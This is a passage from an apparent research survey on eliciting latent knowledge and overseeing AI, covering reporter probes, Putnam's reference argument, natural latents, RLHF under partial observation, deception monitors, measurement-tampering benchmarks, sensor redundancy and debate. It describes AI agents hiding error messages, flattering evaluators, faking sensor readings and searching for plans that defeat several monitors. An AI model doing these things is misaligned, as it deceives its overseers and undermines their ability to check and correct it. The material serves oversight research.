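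The probes therefore mostly generalized toward the truth, even though nothing in their training data required it. Probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output instead. Mallen and colleagues chose the earliest layer that did nearly as well as the best one on the training questions. They could apply this rule without Bob's correct answers, but they adopted it partly because they had seen that middle layers generalized better.

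They also built an alarm that needed no examples of Bob's behavior. It learned the typical pattern of probe outputs across all layers on Alice's easy questions and flagged departures from it. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones with an AUROC of up to 0.95.

These results are encouraging but cover only one alternative to the truth, the model's own output. The experiment had no evaluator whose beliefs matched the truth on easy questions and differed on hard ones, so it did not test for a human simulator. The models also learned Bob's errors through additional training that changed few of their weights. On the models used to compare training methods, the best probe closed 76% of the gap after this training and 69% when training could change all the weights.

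More recent studies also find that models hold knowledge that their answers don't reveal. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a secret, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. The most effective way to reveal the secrets was to write the beginning of the model's reply and let the model continue. *MechELK* (2026), which locates and tests internal features that carry knowledge, reports finding it in 78.3% of cases where the model's answer was wrong or evasive. The researchers in the first study could check what the auditors found because they had planted the secrets themselves, but a developer who doesn't know the secret can't check findings this way.

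### Telling the model who is grading

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that tries to influence generalization by describing the evaluator to the model. In each training prompt, the developers state how reliable or biased the feedback on it is. After training, they tell the model that an ideal evaluator will judge its answer, although no such evaluator took part in training. They hope the model learns how answers depend on the evaluator and can extend that pattern to the ideal one.

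The Alignment Research Center considered a similar proposal in 2022. The overseer would number the evaluators by quality, train a model on their labeled judgments, and then ask the model for the judgment of a far better evaluator. The objection was that the model might learn only how the training data was produced. It might then treat a number that no real evaluator had as meaningless or accidental, and answer badly.

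Harris and colleagues tested their method in two small experiments. In one, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on political articles with progressive or conservative slants and then asked for unbiased ones. Another language model rated how evenly each trained model treated opposing requests. The rate of even-handedness was 49.8% without labels in training, 49.4% with randomly shuffled labels and 64.8% with correct labels. The original model scored 82.0% before this training, so correct labels prevented just under half of the drop that occurred without labels. The grader came from the same model family as the model that wrote the training articles, which may have affected the ratings.

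The other experiment concerned sycophancy. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. The prompt stated the evaluator's suggestibility, s, which ranged from 50% to 150% during training. Rejecting a wrong answer earned a reward of 1, while accepting it earned s. Accepting a correct answer earned the larger of 1 and s, and rejecting it earned nothing. The researchers then tested the model with s = 0.

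| Training | Wrong sums accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Shuffled labels | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct labels | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The averages for correct labels combine two different outcomes. In six of the nine training runs, the model learned to respond strongly to the label, while in the other three it remained sycophantic. The runs differed only in their random seed, so the same data and rewards led to very different behavior.

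This was also an easier test than the vault. Whenever s was below 100%, rejecting a wrong sum earned more reward than accepting it, so part of the training rewarded the truth. If the values of s were evenly spread, a model without labels would earn the same average reward by accepting everything as by checking the sums, which may explain why it did no better than before training. With labels, the model could learn when checking earned more, and at s = 0 it had to extend behavior that training had already rewarded between 50% and 100%. In the vault, no training answer earns the direct translator more reward than the human simulator. A test closer to the vault would train the model only with s above 100%, where accepting wrong sums always earns more, and then test it at s = 0.

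*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studies when training on automatically checked answers teaches a model to make claims it can't support. It offers a way to predict this before training and a training schedule that avoids it. The experiments used small open models on a synthetic task, a coding task and grade-school math. It is not known whether the predicted threshold holds for larger models or open-ended questions.

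## Reports that are consistent but refer to the wrong things

A direct translator needs a dictionary that connects human words such as "diamond" with whatever the predictor uses to represent diamonds. If the dictionary is wrong, the translator's reports can be consistent, and true in the sense the dictionary gives them, but still mislead people who take the words in their ordinary sense. The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed that sentences alone can't determine which dictionary is right.

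### Putnam's permutation argument

The argument extends the relabeling of Sudoku digits to objects. In the appendix to *Reason, Truth and History*, Putnam (1981) permutes the objects in the world and reinterprets every word to match, so that every sentence keeps its truth value.

Suppose that the world contains only a diamond, a photograph of it, and a decoy, and that only the diamond is in the vault. The permutation sends the diamond to the photograph, the photograph to the decoy, and the decoy to the diamond.

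| Expression | Ordinary reading | Permuted reading |
|---|---|---|
| "the diamond" | the diamond | the photograph |
| "the photograph" | the photograph | the decoy |
| "the decoy" | the decoy | the diamond |
| "is in the vault" | true of the diamond only | true of the photograph only |
| "is a picture of" | relates the photograph to the diamond | relates the decoy to the photograph |

"The diamond is in the vault" is true on both readings, and "The decoy is in the vault" is false on both. On the permuted reading, "the diamond" refers to the photograph, and "is in the vault" stands for a property that only the photograph has, such as hanging in the insurer's office.

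This works for every sentence. Suppose a name refers to the object x, and a predicate applies to the objects in the set F. Under the permutation π, the name refers to π(x) and the predicate applies to the objects in π(F). Simple sentences keep their truth values because π(x) is in π(F) exactly when x is in F. Sentences built with "not" and "and" also keep theirs, because they depend only on the truth values of their parts. The same holds for sentences about "everything" or "something", because the permutation only reorders the same three objects. Three objects have 3! = 6 permutations, so six readings fit every sentence equally well.

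The permuted reading can also match the ordinary one in every possible situation. The photograph counts as "in the vault" whenever the diamond is really there, the decoy counts whenever the photograph is really there, and the diamond counts whenever the decoy is really there. If a thief takes the diamond, "The diamond is in the vault" becomes false on both readings.

Putnam's own example is the sentence "A cat is on a mat". As Abbott and Hauser (1995) explain in *Realism, model theory, and linguistic semantics*, he reinterprets "cat" to denote cherries if a cat is on a mat and a cherry is on a tree, cats if a cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree, and quarks otherwise. He similarly reinterprets "mat" to denote trees, mats or quarks, and leaves the meaning of "on" unchanged. The sentence is still true in the same possible worlds.

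Putnam's theorem requires only that some predicate apply to some things but not to all. Barr points out in *Note on a Theorem of Putnam's* that this is not quite enough in a finite world. Ed Keenan had found a counterexample in a world of two objects, where no permutation changes the relation "is identical to". The vault example avoids this problem because "is in the vault" applies to one object out of three. Barr proved that the theorem does hold in infinite worlds. If the objects in such a world form infinitely many groups, even "is identical to" has a rival reading, "is in the same group as".

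### Harmless and harmful misreadings

So no set of accepted sentences, however large, fixes what its words refer to. Adding the sentence "'Diamond' refers to diamonds" doesn't help, because the permutation also reinterprets "refers".

The sentences can still be informative. A reporter that used the permuted reading in every situation would answer "yes" exactly when the diamond was in the vault. An overseer who took its answers in the ordinary sense would never be misled about the diamond, so this kind of mismatch is harmless.

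A related argument is more troubling because it only requires the accepted sentences to be true in the actual situation. Suppose a thief has replaced the diamond in the vault with the decoy, and a reporter claims that the diamond is in the vault and the decoy is not. Both claims are false, but they would be true if "the diamond" referred to the decoy and "the decoy" referred to the diamond, even if "in the vault" kept its ordinary meaning.

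In *Models and Reality*, Putnam (1980) bases the general version on Gödel's completeness theorem, which implies that every consistent first-order theory is true on some interpretation. He concludes that it makes no sense to suppose that a theory could pass every possible test and still be false. In *Putnam's Paradox*, Lewis (1984) rejects this conclusion but accepts that almost any world can satisfy almost any consistent theory, if the world contains enough things. He adds that the argument does not change the world or its objects, and that the only difficulty is that too many interpretations make a theory true.

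### Cheap truth in a neural network

Putnam already saw that the problem would arise for machines. Cognitive psychologists had proposed that the brain computes in an internal language called "mentalese". Putnam objected that a program refers only to what is inside the computer, so it can't by itself determine which external things its symbols stand for.

The same difficulty affects attempts to elicit latent knowledge. Training a reporter on people's answers amounts to searching for a dictionary that makes those answers true of the predictor's internal states. A translator between two human languages can ask native speakers of both whether a translation is right, but the predictor provides no such check. If people wrongly believe that the diamond is safe, training will favor a dictionary that makes "The diamond is safe" true, perhaps by mapping "diamond" to the predictor's representation of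 the picture.

In the extreme case, a reporter could give the same answers as a human simulator by predicting what a person would say, and then construct an interpretation of the predictor's state that makes each answer true. More training answers would rule out some interpretations that fit by accident, but not a procedure that builds a new interpretation for every video. Requiring reports to be true under some interpretation therefore rules out almost nothing unless the developers also restrict which interpretations are allowed.

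Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, found a similar problem in research that tries to identify the algorithm a network uses. Researchers propose a map between the network's activations and the steps of an algorithm. They test the map by replacing part of the network's internal state with the state from a different input and checking whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be mapped to any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complicated. In one experiment, they mapped language models with random weights to an algorithm for working out which person in a sentence receives something. The maps predicted the effects of the replacements with 100% accuracy, although the models were untrained and had learned nothing about people or sentences.

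Requiring the map to be linear removes the problem, but this assumes that networks encode information linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite strong evidence that some concepts are encoded nonlinearly. They also found that the map needed for a perfect match became simpler as training progressed, so the complexity of a successful map may indicate whether it describes the network or merely fits it.

### Causal contact and "just more theory"

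One reply to Putnam is that "diamond" refers to diamonds because diamonds, not photographs or decoys, caused people to use the word. Putnam answers that a causal theory of reference is "just adding more theory". In the example, the overseer might add the sentence "The diamond caused people to say 'diamond'". The permuted reading takes "caused" to relate the photograph to the word, so the sentence is true on that reading too.

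Lewis, like Michael Devitt before him, replies that a correct interpretation must obey the causal constraint itself, not just make a description of the constraint true. The photograph did not cause people to use the word, so the permuted reading fails no matter which sentences it makes true.

Michael Resnik supported this distinction with a theorem of Alfred Tarski's. Putnam's answer assumes that a theory can express every condition its interpretations satisfy. But Tarski proved that a consistent theory that includes arithmetic can't define truth for its own sentences, so it can't express the condition that all of them are true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* (2001), most philosophers seem to side with Lewis and Resnik, but it's an open question whether newer defenses of Putnam by Igor Douven, Barry Taylor and Tim Button succeed.

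Putnam's own solution was to argue that understanding a language means knowing how to verify its sentences, which leaves no further question about what the words refer to. This helps little with the vault, because the overseer is worried about thefts that people cannot verify.

The difference between a constraint and a description of it matters in practice to an overseer. A reporter's assurance that its word "diamond" tracks diamonds is just another sentence to interpret. If the overseer swaps the real diamond for the decoy and observes which of the predictor's internal states change, the result depends on the objects themselves. The overseer is also better off than Putnam's opponents, whose whole language was in question, because the overseer's own words already have meanings and only the network's states need interpreting.

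Causal contact can therefore fix what a report refers to, but only if the overseer knows which object is the diamond and can separate it from everything else in the causal chain. Putnam mentions that the main cause of our beliefs about electrons may be textbooks. Likewise, the main cause of a predictor's "diamond" state may be a pattern of light in the camera. Removing the diamond while leaving the pattern in place would show which of the two the state tracks, but removing both at once would not.

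Lewis's argument requires only that some constraint on reference exists, even if no one can find it, but an overseer has to find such a constraint and check that the reporter follows it.

### Natural candidates for reference

Lewis prefers a constraint, taken from G. H. Merrill, on the things referred to. Most classes of objects are arbitrary, while a few reflect real similarities. The silver things form a more natural class than the green things, and the green things form a far more natural class than a random assortment. Lewis holds that the correct interpretation best balances making people's beliefs true with choosing natural referents.

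This counts against the permuted meaning of "is in the vault", whose definition needs a separate clause for each object. But someone who grew up with the permuted meaning would need an equally long definition for the ordinary one. Length can favor one of them only if definitions have to start from a particular vocabulary. Lewis starts from fundamental physical properties, such as mass and charge, and considers a property less natural the longer the chain of definitions linking it to them.

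Naturalness is an anchor that relies on an outside assumption. Developers make a similar assumption when they penalize complicated reporters or allow only linear maps, and they too must choose a language in which to measure complexity. Assuming naturalness rules out bizarre readings better than ordinary mistakes. The diamond and the decoy are both natural objects, so naturalness gives little reason to prefer either as the referent of "the diamond". For a network trained to predict video, "looks like a diamond" may be a simpler concept than "is a diamond". Lewis accepts that some indeterminacy remains. He considers rabbits at most slightly more natural than "undetached rabbit-parts", an example from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine.

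### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, replace this general appeal to naturalness with conditions that researchers can state mathematically. Alice and Bob each have a model of the same two observable quantities, X₁ and X₂, and both models give them the same probabilities. Each model also contains a latent, an unobserved variable that explains how X₁ and X₂ are related. Alice's latent is natural if it meets two conditions:

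- **Mediation:** once the latent is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
- **Redundancy:** X₁ alone determines the latent, and so does X₂.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium approximately meets both conditions. Either of two distant portions of the gas is enough to determine the temperature, and given the temperature, the detailed states of the two portions are nearly independent.

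Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's latent is natural and Bob's satisfies mediation, anyone who knows the value of Bob's latent can calculate the value of Alice's. By redundancy, Alice's latent is a function of X₁ and also a function of X₂, so the two functions always agree. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are independent once Bob's latent is known, so the two functions are independent too. Two independent quantities can always agree only if both are constant, so the value of Bob's latent determines the value of Alice's.

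Only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, since once he knows X₁ he can learn nothing more about it from X₂. He could also use X₂. If Alice can recover a latent from Bob's model in both cases, she can recover it from either variable alone, so the latent must satisfy redundancy.

The result tolerates small errors. Suppose Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The second batch almost always has the same majority, so knowing it leaves on average only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority. The theorem guarantees that knowing the coin's bias would leave at most about 0.12 bits.

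In the vault example, X₁ and X₂ could be the results of two gem tests that each reliably distinguish diamonds from imitations. If the results are otherwise independent, "is a real diamond" is a natural latent. Any predictor that gives the test results the same probabilities as people do, and explains how they are related, then contains enough information to recover this concept. If X₁ and X₂ are instead pictures from two cameras, and the decoy looks real in both, the natural latent is only "looks like a diamond".

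The anchor that natural latents provide thus depends on which observations are chosen. Using it also requires the predictor and people to make the same predictions, but an overseer most needs a translation in situations that the predictor understands and people don't. For some pairs of observations, no natural latent exists. Even when one does, the theorem doesn't show that the translation is simple enough for training to find. It also doesn't determine the labels, since a variable that is 1 for diamonds and 0 for imitations carries the same information as one with the numbers reversed.

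Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that people still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents. They note that babies learn new words from just a few examples, so babies must narrow down the possible meanings before they hear the word. Natural latents could narrow the candidates for "diamond" in the same way, but an overseer would still need labeled cases in which the remaining candidates differ.

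## Sensors and human viewers that see only part of what happens

People who rate an AI agent's work rarely see everything it did. An agent that installs software may run hundreds of commands, while the user reads only a short log. Developers often train such agents with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of results, a program infers from their choices how much reward each result deserves, and the agent learns to maximize that reward. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyzes what this method teaches an agent when people see only part of its behavior.

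### What the feedback leaves open

In their model, each sequence of events s has a return G(s), which is its total value to the human. The human sees only an observation o, such as the log, and believes with probability B(s | o) that s is what happened. The human's estimate of the return is the average under that belief:

estimated return of o = sum over s of B(s | o) × G(s).

Given two observations, the human prefers the first with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where d is the first's estimated return minus the second's, and β measures how reliably the human picks the one with the higher estimate.

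Suppose an installation can go in four ways and produce two kinds of log:

| What happens | Log | Human's belief given that log | True return | Rival return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works, no messages | clean | 80% | 10 | 6 |
| Fails, agent hides the errors | clean | 20% | −5 | 11 |
| Fails, errors appear | errors | 90% | 0 | 1 |
| Works, false alarm appears | errors | 10% | 10 | 1 |

With the true returns, the human values a clean log at 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−5) = 7 and an error log at 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1. The rival returns give the same two values, 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 11 = 7 and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 1. A hidden failure is the worst of the four outcomes under the true returns and the best under the rival returns, but a human with either set of values prefers the clean log equally often (95% of the time if β = 0.5), so no number of comparisons can reveal which set of values the human has.

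The rival returns differ from the true ones by amounts that cancel out under the human's beliefs. For the clean log, lowering the first return by 4 and raising the second by 16 changes the estimate by 0.8 × (−4) + 0.2 × 16 = 0. Any multiple of this change also cancels out, so infinitely many sets of returns fit the feedback. Adding the same number to every return doesn't affect the choices either, but this is harmless because the best behavior stays the same. Apart from that constant, the four returns have three independent differences, and the feedback determines only one number, the clean log's lead of 6 points, which leaves two free.

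Lang and colleagues call this remaining freedom the ambiguity. It consists of the changes to G that average to zero under the beliefs for every observation and that could come from assigning rewards to individual states.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Standard RLHF assumes the human saw everything. In the example, it would assign a return of 7 to both sequences with a clean log and a return of 1 to both with an error log. An agent trained on these returns maximizes how good its work looks to the human.

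Suppose the installation fails half the time, and the agent decides in advance whether to hide error messages:

| Behavior | True return | Apparent return | Average overestimate | Average underestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show errors | 5 | 4 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Hide errors | 2.5 | 7 | 6 | 1.5 |

Training favors hiding errors, although the user would be better off seeing them. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. A policy (a rule for choosing actions) exhibits it relative to another policy if its average overestimate and apparent return are both higher. Here, hiding errors gives a higher apparent return as long as the human thinks a clean log is more than 40% likely to mean success. When Lang and colleagues simulated a similar installation, the agent stopped hiding errors exactly where their theory predicted.

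The opposite failure is overjustification, in which a policy reduces the average underestimate but also lowers the true return. Suppose the installation is certain to work, and the agent can print a long log that proves it. Printing the log lowers the true return from 10 to 8, because the user has to read it, but raises the apparent return from 7 to 8, so training favors the long log. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends an entire weekly meeting explaining last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next. In the example, the incentive would disappear if the human trusted clean logs more than 87% of the time.

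They prove that at least one of these failures must occur if the best-looking policy is not truly the best and the truly best policy does not look the best. The theorem assumes that each sequence of events always produces the same observation. It follows from an identity:

apparent return = true return + average overestimate − average underestimate.

The best-looking policy has a higher apparent return and a lower true return than the truly best one. So its return must be either overestimated by more, which is deceptive inflation, or underestimated by less, which is overjustification. The argument doesn't require the agent to intend anything.

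It does require the human to misjudge the agent's policy. A human who knew that the agent always hid errors would value a clean log at only 2.5, the true average. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) proves that a human who knows the assistant's policy and how the environment works can keep well-calibrated beliefs even if the assistant suppresses information. The human becomes less certain but not systematically wrong.

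Emmons and colleagues also show that an assistant that fully shares the human's goals may suppress information. It might do so to signal something else it knows, to learn the human's preferences from the choice they then make, or to simplify a decision for a human prone to error. A rule against all suppression would therefore block some helpful actions.

### Modeling what the human believed

A learner that knows the human's beliefs can look for returns that, together with those beliefs, would explain the human's feedback. Lang and colleagues tested this method with a simulated human in four settings. Standard RLHF never found the best behavior, while the adjusted method found it in three. The setting where it failed had an ambiguity like the one in the table, but so did one of the three settings where it succeeded, which the researchers attribute to luck. They also give an example in which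 some returns that fit the feedback lead to worse behavior than standard RLHF does. If there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns.

An assumption about what the human values can remove the ambiguity. Suppose the human cares only whether the software works, so that every success is worth w and every failure f. The estimates are 0.8w + 0.2f for a clean log and 0.1w + 0.9f for an error log, and the difference is 0.7(w − f). If the feedback shows a difference of 7, a success must be worth 10 points more than a failure. The learner can then calculate the value of a hidden failure, even though the human has never knowingly seen one.

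Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, generalize this idea. They assume that the human values features of a situation, such as "the software works", and forms beliefs about which features are present. The ambiguity disappears if every change to the features' values that preserves all the human's estimates also preserves all the true returns. It remains if, for example, both logs leave the human 50% sure that the software works. The estimates are then equal whatever w and f are, so the feedback contains no information about w or f.

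In one example, a human approves of code after missing a security vulnerability. A learner that knows the human believed the code was secure can infer that the human was approving of secure code rather than the vulnerable code.

Another of their examples, with a hand and a button, uses features that a symmetry leaves unchanged. In a simple version, a robot hand must reach a button, and the human cares only about the distance between them, which stays the same when both slide together across the table. If the human's camera covers only the left half of the table, the learner can still infer from feedback on that half how much the human values each distance. Unlike the symmetries that harm an overseer, this one changes what the human can see but leaves the correct answer the same, so the learner can apply those values to the right half too. But it has to assume that the symmetry holds, because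 the human has never rated anything on the right half.

Writing out a person's beliefs about every possible sequence of events is impractical, so Lang and Forré propose using a neural network's internal features as a stand-in. If the human lacks information but interprets what is visible as well as the network does, developers can train the reward model on only what the human saw, then apply the learned values to the full record. A reward model trained on the full record could learn to give hidden failures a high reward, because its training data would pair those failures with the human's approval. The proposal works only if the network has features that match the human's concepts and infers the same things from a log as the human does.

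### A monitor that reads the whole record

Developers can also show the evaluator more. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, train a second model to monitor the agent. The monitor reads the agent's whole record and describes any deception it finds, and a verifier checks the description against the record. The monitor's reward is c for correctly exposing deception, 0 for correctly reporting none, and −c otherwise. When the verifier confirms a deception, the agent receives a penalty. In the installation example, a penalty above 6 points for each hidden failure would make showing errors the better choice, since the two choices score equally at 6 points (7 − 0.5 × 6 = 4).

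Li and colleagues prove that with a perfect verifier and large enough penalties, in every equilibrium the monitor reports correctly and the agent doesn't deceive. The verifier can also make some mistakes. A correct report deserves a score at least c higher than an incorrect one, so if the verifier's average score for any report is off by less than c/2, correct reports score higher on average. The penalties must still outweigh what the agent gains by deceiving.

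In tests on agents with 4 to 8 billion parameters, the method beat the strongest alternatives by 26.0% at reducing deception in role-playing, and by 15.3% and 39.8% at completing search and shopping tasks without deception. The gains persisted when the monitor was less capable than the agent.

The guarantee depends on the verifier's error, which the developers can measure only on cases where they know whether the agent was deceptive. It also assumes that the record is accurate. A record of commands shows that the agent hid an error message, but a record of events in the physical world comes from sensors, and the agent may be able to change their readings.

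### Tampering with measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents four datasets for studying systems that manipulate several measurements at once to make a bad outcome look good. Each dataset has a trusted part, in which the measurements always match the truth, and an untrusted part, in which they sometimes don't. An example where all the measurements indicate success is a real positive if the outcome is a success and a fake positive if it is a failure. The task is to tell the two apart without correct labels for the untrusted part.

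One dataset adapts the diamond in the vault into short Python programs. In one fake positive, a robber replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock. Other code has already changed the functions that report the contents' shininess and name, so all three measurements still indicate a diamond.

The researchers first trained language models to predict the measurements, then looked for ways to turn these predictors into detectors of tampering:

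| Dataset | Question | Measurements | Predicting whether all measurements are positive (AUROC) | Detecting fake positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vault programs | Is the diamond still there? | shine, hardness, printed name | 0.93 | four methods clearly beat simple baselines |
| Stories about an AI with a profit target | Did it really earn the money? | bank website, call to the bank, transaction records | 0.91 | best method far from perfect |
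| Rewritten texts | Did the original text meet a condition? | three properties of the new text | 0.75 | best method well below training on correct labels |
| Computer functions | Is the function correct? | 5 to 10 test cases | 0.80 | no method beat the baselines by much |

(Roger and colleagues are inconsistent about the vault programs. They describe the four methods both as close to a probe trained on correct labels and as not close to it.)

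The baselines were models trained to predict the combined measurements, either on the trusted examples alone or on all examples. The most successful alternative used examples of failed tampering. If two cameras give conflicting measurements of the diamond, something has interfered with at least one of them. The researchers trained a probe to distinguish trusted examples from untrusted ones with conflicting measurements, then applied it to examples where every measurement was positive. They hoped the internal signs of partial tampering would also appear when tampering was complete.

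Another method trained a probe to distinguish trusted positives from untrusted ones, on the theory that fake positives look stranger than real ones. A third removed from the activations the direction that best indicated whether all the measurements were positive, then trained a probe on the trusted examples. The fourth left some untrusted examples out when training the combined prediction, so that the model would have less reason to connect signs of tampering with that prediction. According to the researchers' companion article, *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, the fourth method worked only on the vault programs. The probe for conflicting measurements was the best method on two of the other three datasets, but it was worse than the simplest baselines on the computer functions. A function can fail some tests because of a bug, so conflicting results on that dataset are weak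 evidence of tampering.

The datasets were also fixed. No system was trying to produce fake positives that these detectors would miss.

### Later work on similar tasks

A second idea from the same study is that real and fake positives may have different causes inside the predictor. On trusted examples, the measurements agree because the diamond is there, whereas in a fake positive they agree because something has manipulated them all. A detector could learn how the model normally arrives at a prediction and flag cases where it arrives at one differently.

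In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tried many detectors of this kind on quirky models, like the ones that made errors for Bob. Some worked well on particular tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. The researchers concluded that such detectors may be useful in low-stakes settings but aren't ready for high-stakes ones.

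*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports better results on backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that a particular trigger activates. The method estimates how far trusted examples account for a model's response to a new input and flags responses they don't explain. Its AUROC was above 0.98 for several types of backdoor in language models, even when attackers had disguised the activations well enough to defeat other detectors. This is encouraging for detecting tampering, but a planted backdoor may be easier to separate from normal behavior than a theft that uses the same knowledge of cameras and locks as honest protection does.

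*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) studies cases in which a misleading cue matches the correct label on every training example, as "all the sensors are positive" does in the trusted part of the vault dataset. It addresses this by learning several concepts instead of one. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee et al.) had earlier applied a similar approach to images and text. Its method learns several functions that fit the training data but disagree on new examples, then selects one using a few correct labels.

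For the vault, one verified fake positive is enough to reject the rule "all the sensors are positive". But the overseer can verify it only with a measurement that the tampering didn't affect.

### What makes a measurement an anchor

A physical measurement distinguishes two situations only if it meets two conditions. Let r be the reading, x the fact in question and a the system's actions.

- **Dependence:** the probability of r is different when x is true and when it is false.
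- **No outside influence:** P(r | x, a) = P(r | x) for every action a available to the system, so the system can change the reading only by changing the fact.

If both conditions hold, the overseer can calibrate the measurement on thefts people understand and rely on it for thefts they don't. A theft behind a screen must produce the same distribution of readings as a clumsy one, because the diamond is missing in both.

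A thermometer in a sealed room next door satisfies the second condition but not the first. The vault camera satisfies the first on ordinary days but fails the second if the system can put a screen in front of it. Suppose instead that a chip attached to the diamond sends signals with a secret digital signature. The system can't forge the signals, but a thief can detach the chip and leave it in the vault. The signals would then show that the chip is there, but not whether the diamond is.

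An AI that runs a power plant might hack the plant's meters, or buy electricity and resell it instead of generating any. A meter controlled by the grid operator would prevent the hacking. But it measures how much electricity the plant delivers, so it would not show that the plant had bought the power elsewhere. The overseer would also have to measure something that changes with generation but not with trading, such as fuel consumption.

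The effects of a change can sometimes reveal whether a sensor has failed. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) uses a graph of causes and effects to distinguish a faulty measurement from a real change in the process it measures. Suppose a scale under the diamond shows a lower weight, and the scale rests on a spring that normally compresses in proportion to the load. If the spring has expanded by the right amount, the weight has changed. If the spring hasn't moved, the scale is probably wrong. This check works for ordinary faults, but it can't detect a thief who replaces the diamond with a stone of equal weight, because both readings stay the same.

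### What a second sensor adds

Suppose each sensor misses 10% of thefts and never gives a false alarm. Adding sensors helps more if they miss different thefts. In the middle column below, all the sensors miss the same 2% of thefts, for example because the thief cuts a shared cable, and their other misses are independent.

| Sensors | Thefts missed by all, if failures are independent | If 2% of thefts defeat every sensor | If the sensors always fail together |
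|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.7% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.1% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 2.0% | 10% |

If theft and safety are equally likely, the overseer's lowest possible error rate is half of these numbers. It is 5% with one sensor, 0.5% with two independent sensors, and still 5% with two that always fail together. With the shared cable, the rate can't fall below 1% however many sensors the overseer installs, so protecting the cable soon matters more than adding sensors.

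Several sensors can also expose an attacker who usually fools each one. If a thief can fool each of three cameras 90% of the time, independently, the thief fools all three in 0.9³ ≈ 73% of thefts. In the other 27%, at least one camera shows an empty pedestal. The chance of fooling all three cameras in each of ten thefts is about 4%. This helps when the overseer can tolerate losing some diamonds before stopping the thief.

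These calculations treat plans as if the system chose them at random. A system that can predict the sensors' readings will select plans that fool them. Suppose three independent sensors each miss 10% of possible plans for a theft, so one plan in 1,000 fools all of them. A system that examines 5,000 such plans has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one that fools all three. Adding another such sensor makes the search ten times as long. That may stop a human thief, but a system that can simulate millions of plans could still defeat five or six sensors.

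### Whether more sensors only move the problem

The overseer still sees only readings, not the diamond, so adding sensors doesn't help if a capable system can fake the new readings too. It can do this if a single action changes all of them. If ten cameras send their pictures through one computer, whoever controls the computer can produce the same ten pictures with or without the diamond, and the total variation distance stays at 0. Also, if developers reward the system for satisfying each new sensor, and it can learn to do so without protecting the diamond, each new reading becomes another target for tampering.

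The reply is wrong if there is some reading the system can't affect, just as the factory that mispainted the compass couldn't affect the sunrise. For the vault, this might be a reading taken by an inspector who arrives unannounced with a gem tester that has never been connected to the system. The reading is an anchor only as long as the system can't predict the visits, deceive the inspector or put the diamond back before the inspector checks.

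An overseer may only need to make tampering take more effort than honest work. Suppose a system must spend 100 units of effort to protect a diamond and 30 to fake each sensor. Faking three sensors takes only 90 units, so the overseer needs a fourth, which raises the total to 120. This calculation fails if the same trick works on several sensors, or if the system gains something from the diamond's theft.

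Measurements also come too late for some decisions. Roger and colleagues note that if carrying out a plan once could be catastrophic, an overseer can't safely do so just to measure its effects. They suggest asking the AI to predict the measurements and checking the plan for tampering before anyone carries it out. The overseer depends on the AI's predictions and has no actual measurements to compare them with until the plan has run.

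## Debate before a judge who cannot check every claim

An overseer who can't tell whether an AI system's answer is right can have a second system look for mistakes in it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes turning this into a game. Two systems state their answers to a question and take turns making short statements, then a human judge picks as the winner the one that said the most useful true things. Developers train both to win, in the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. After training, users can take a system's opening answer without holding the debate.

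### Narrowing a disagreement

The full argument for an answer may have millions of steps, but the debaters can narrow their dispute to one step. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with counting primes. In a small version, Alice claims that there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She must say how many are in each half of the range, Bob picks the half he disputes, and they repeat this on that half until one number is left.

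| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Her counts for the two halves | True counts | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 2 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 15 |

The judge only has to check Alice's additions and notice that 15 is 3 × 5. Alice could have hidden the extra prime elsewhere, but a false total always requires a false count for at least one half. If her total had been true, she could have given true counts in every round, and Bob would have lost at the last number. Each round halves the range, so a dispute about a million numbers takes 20 rounds.

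### The mirrored debate

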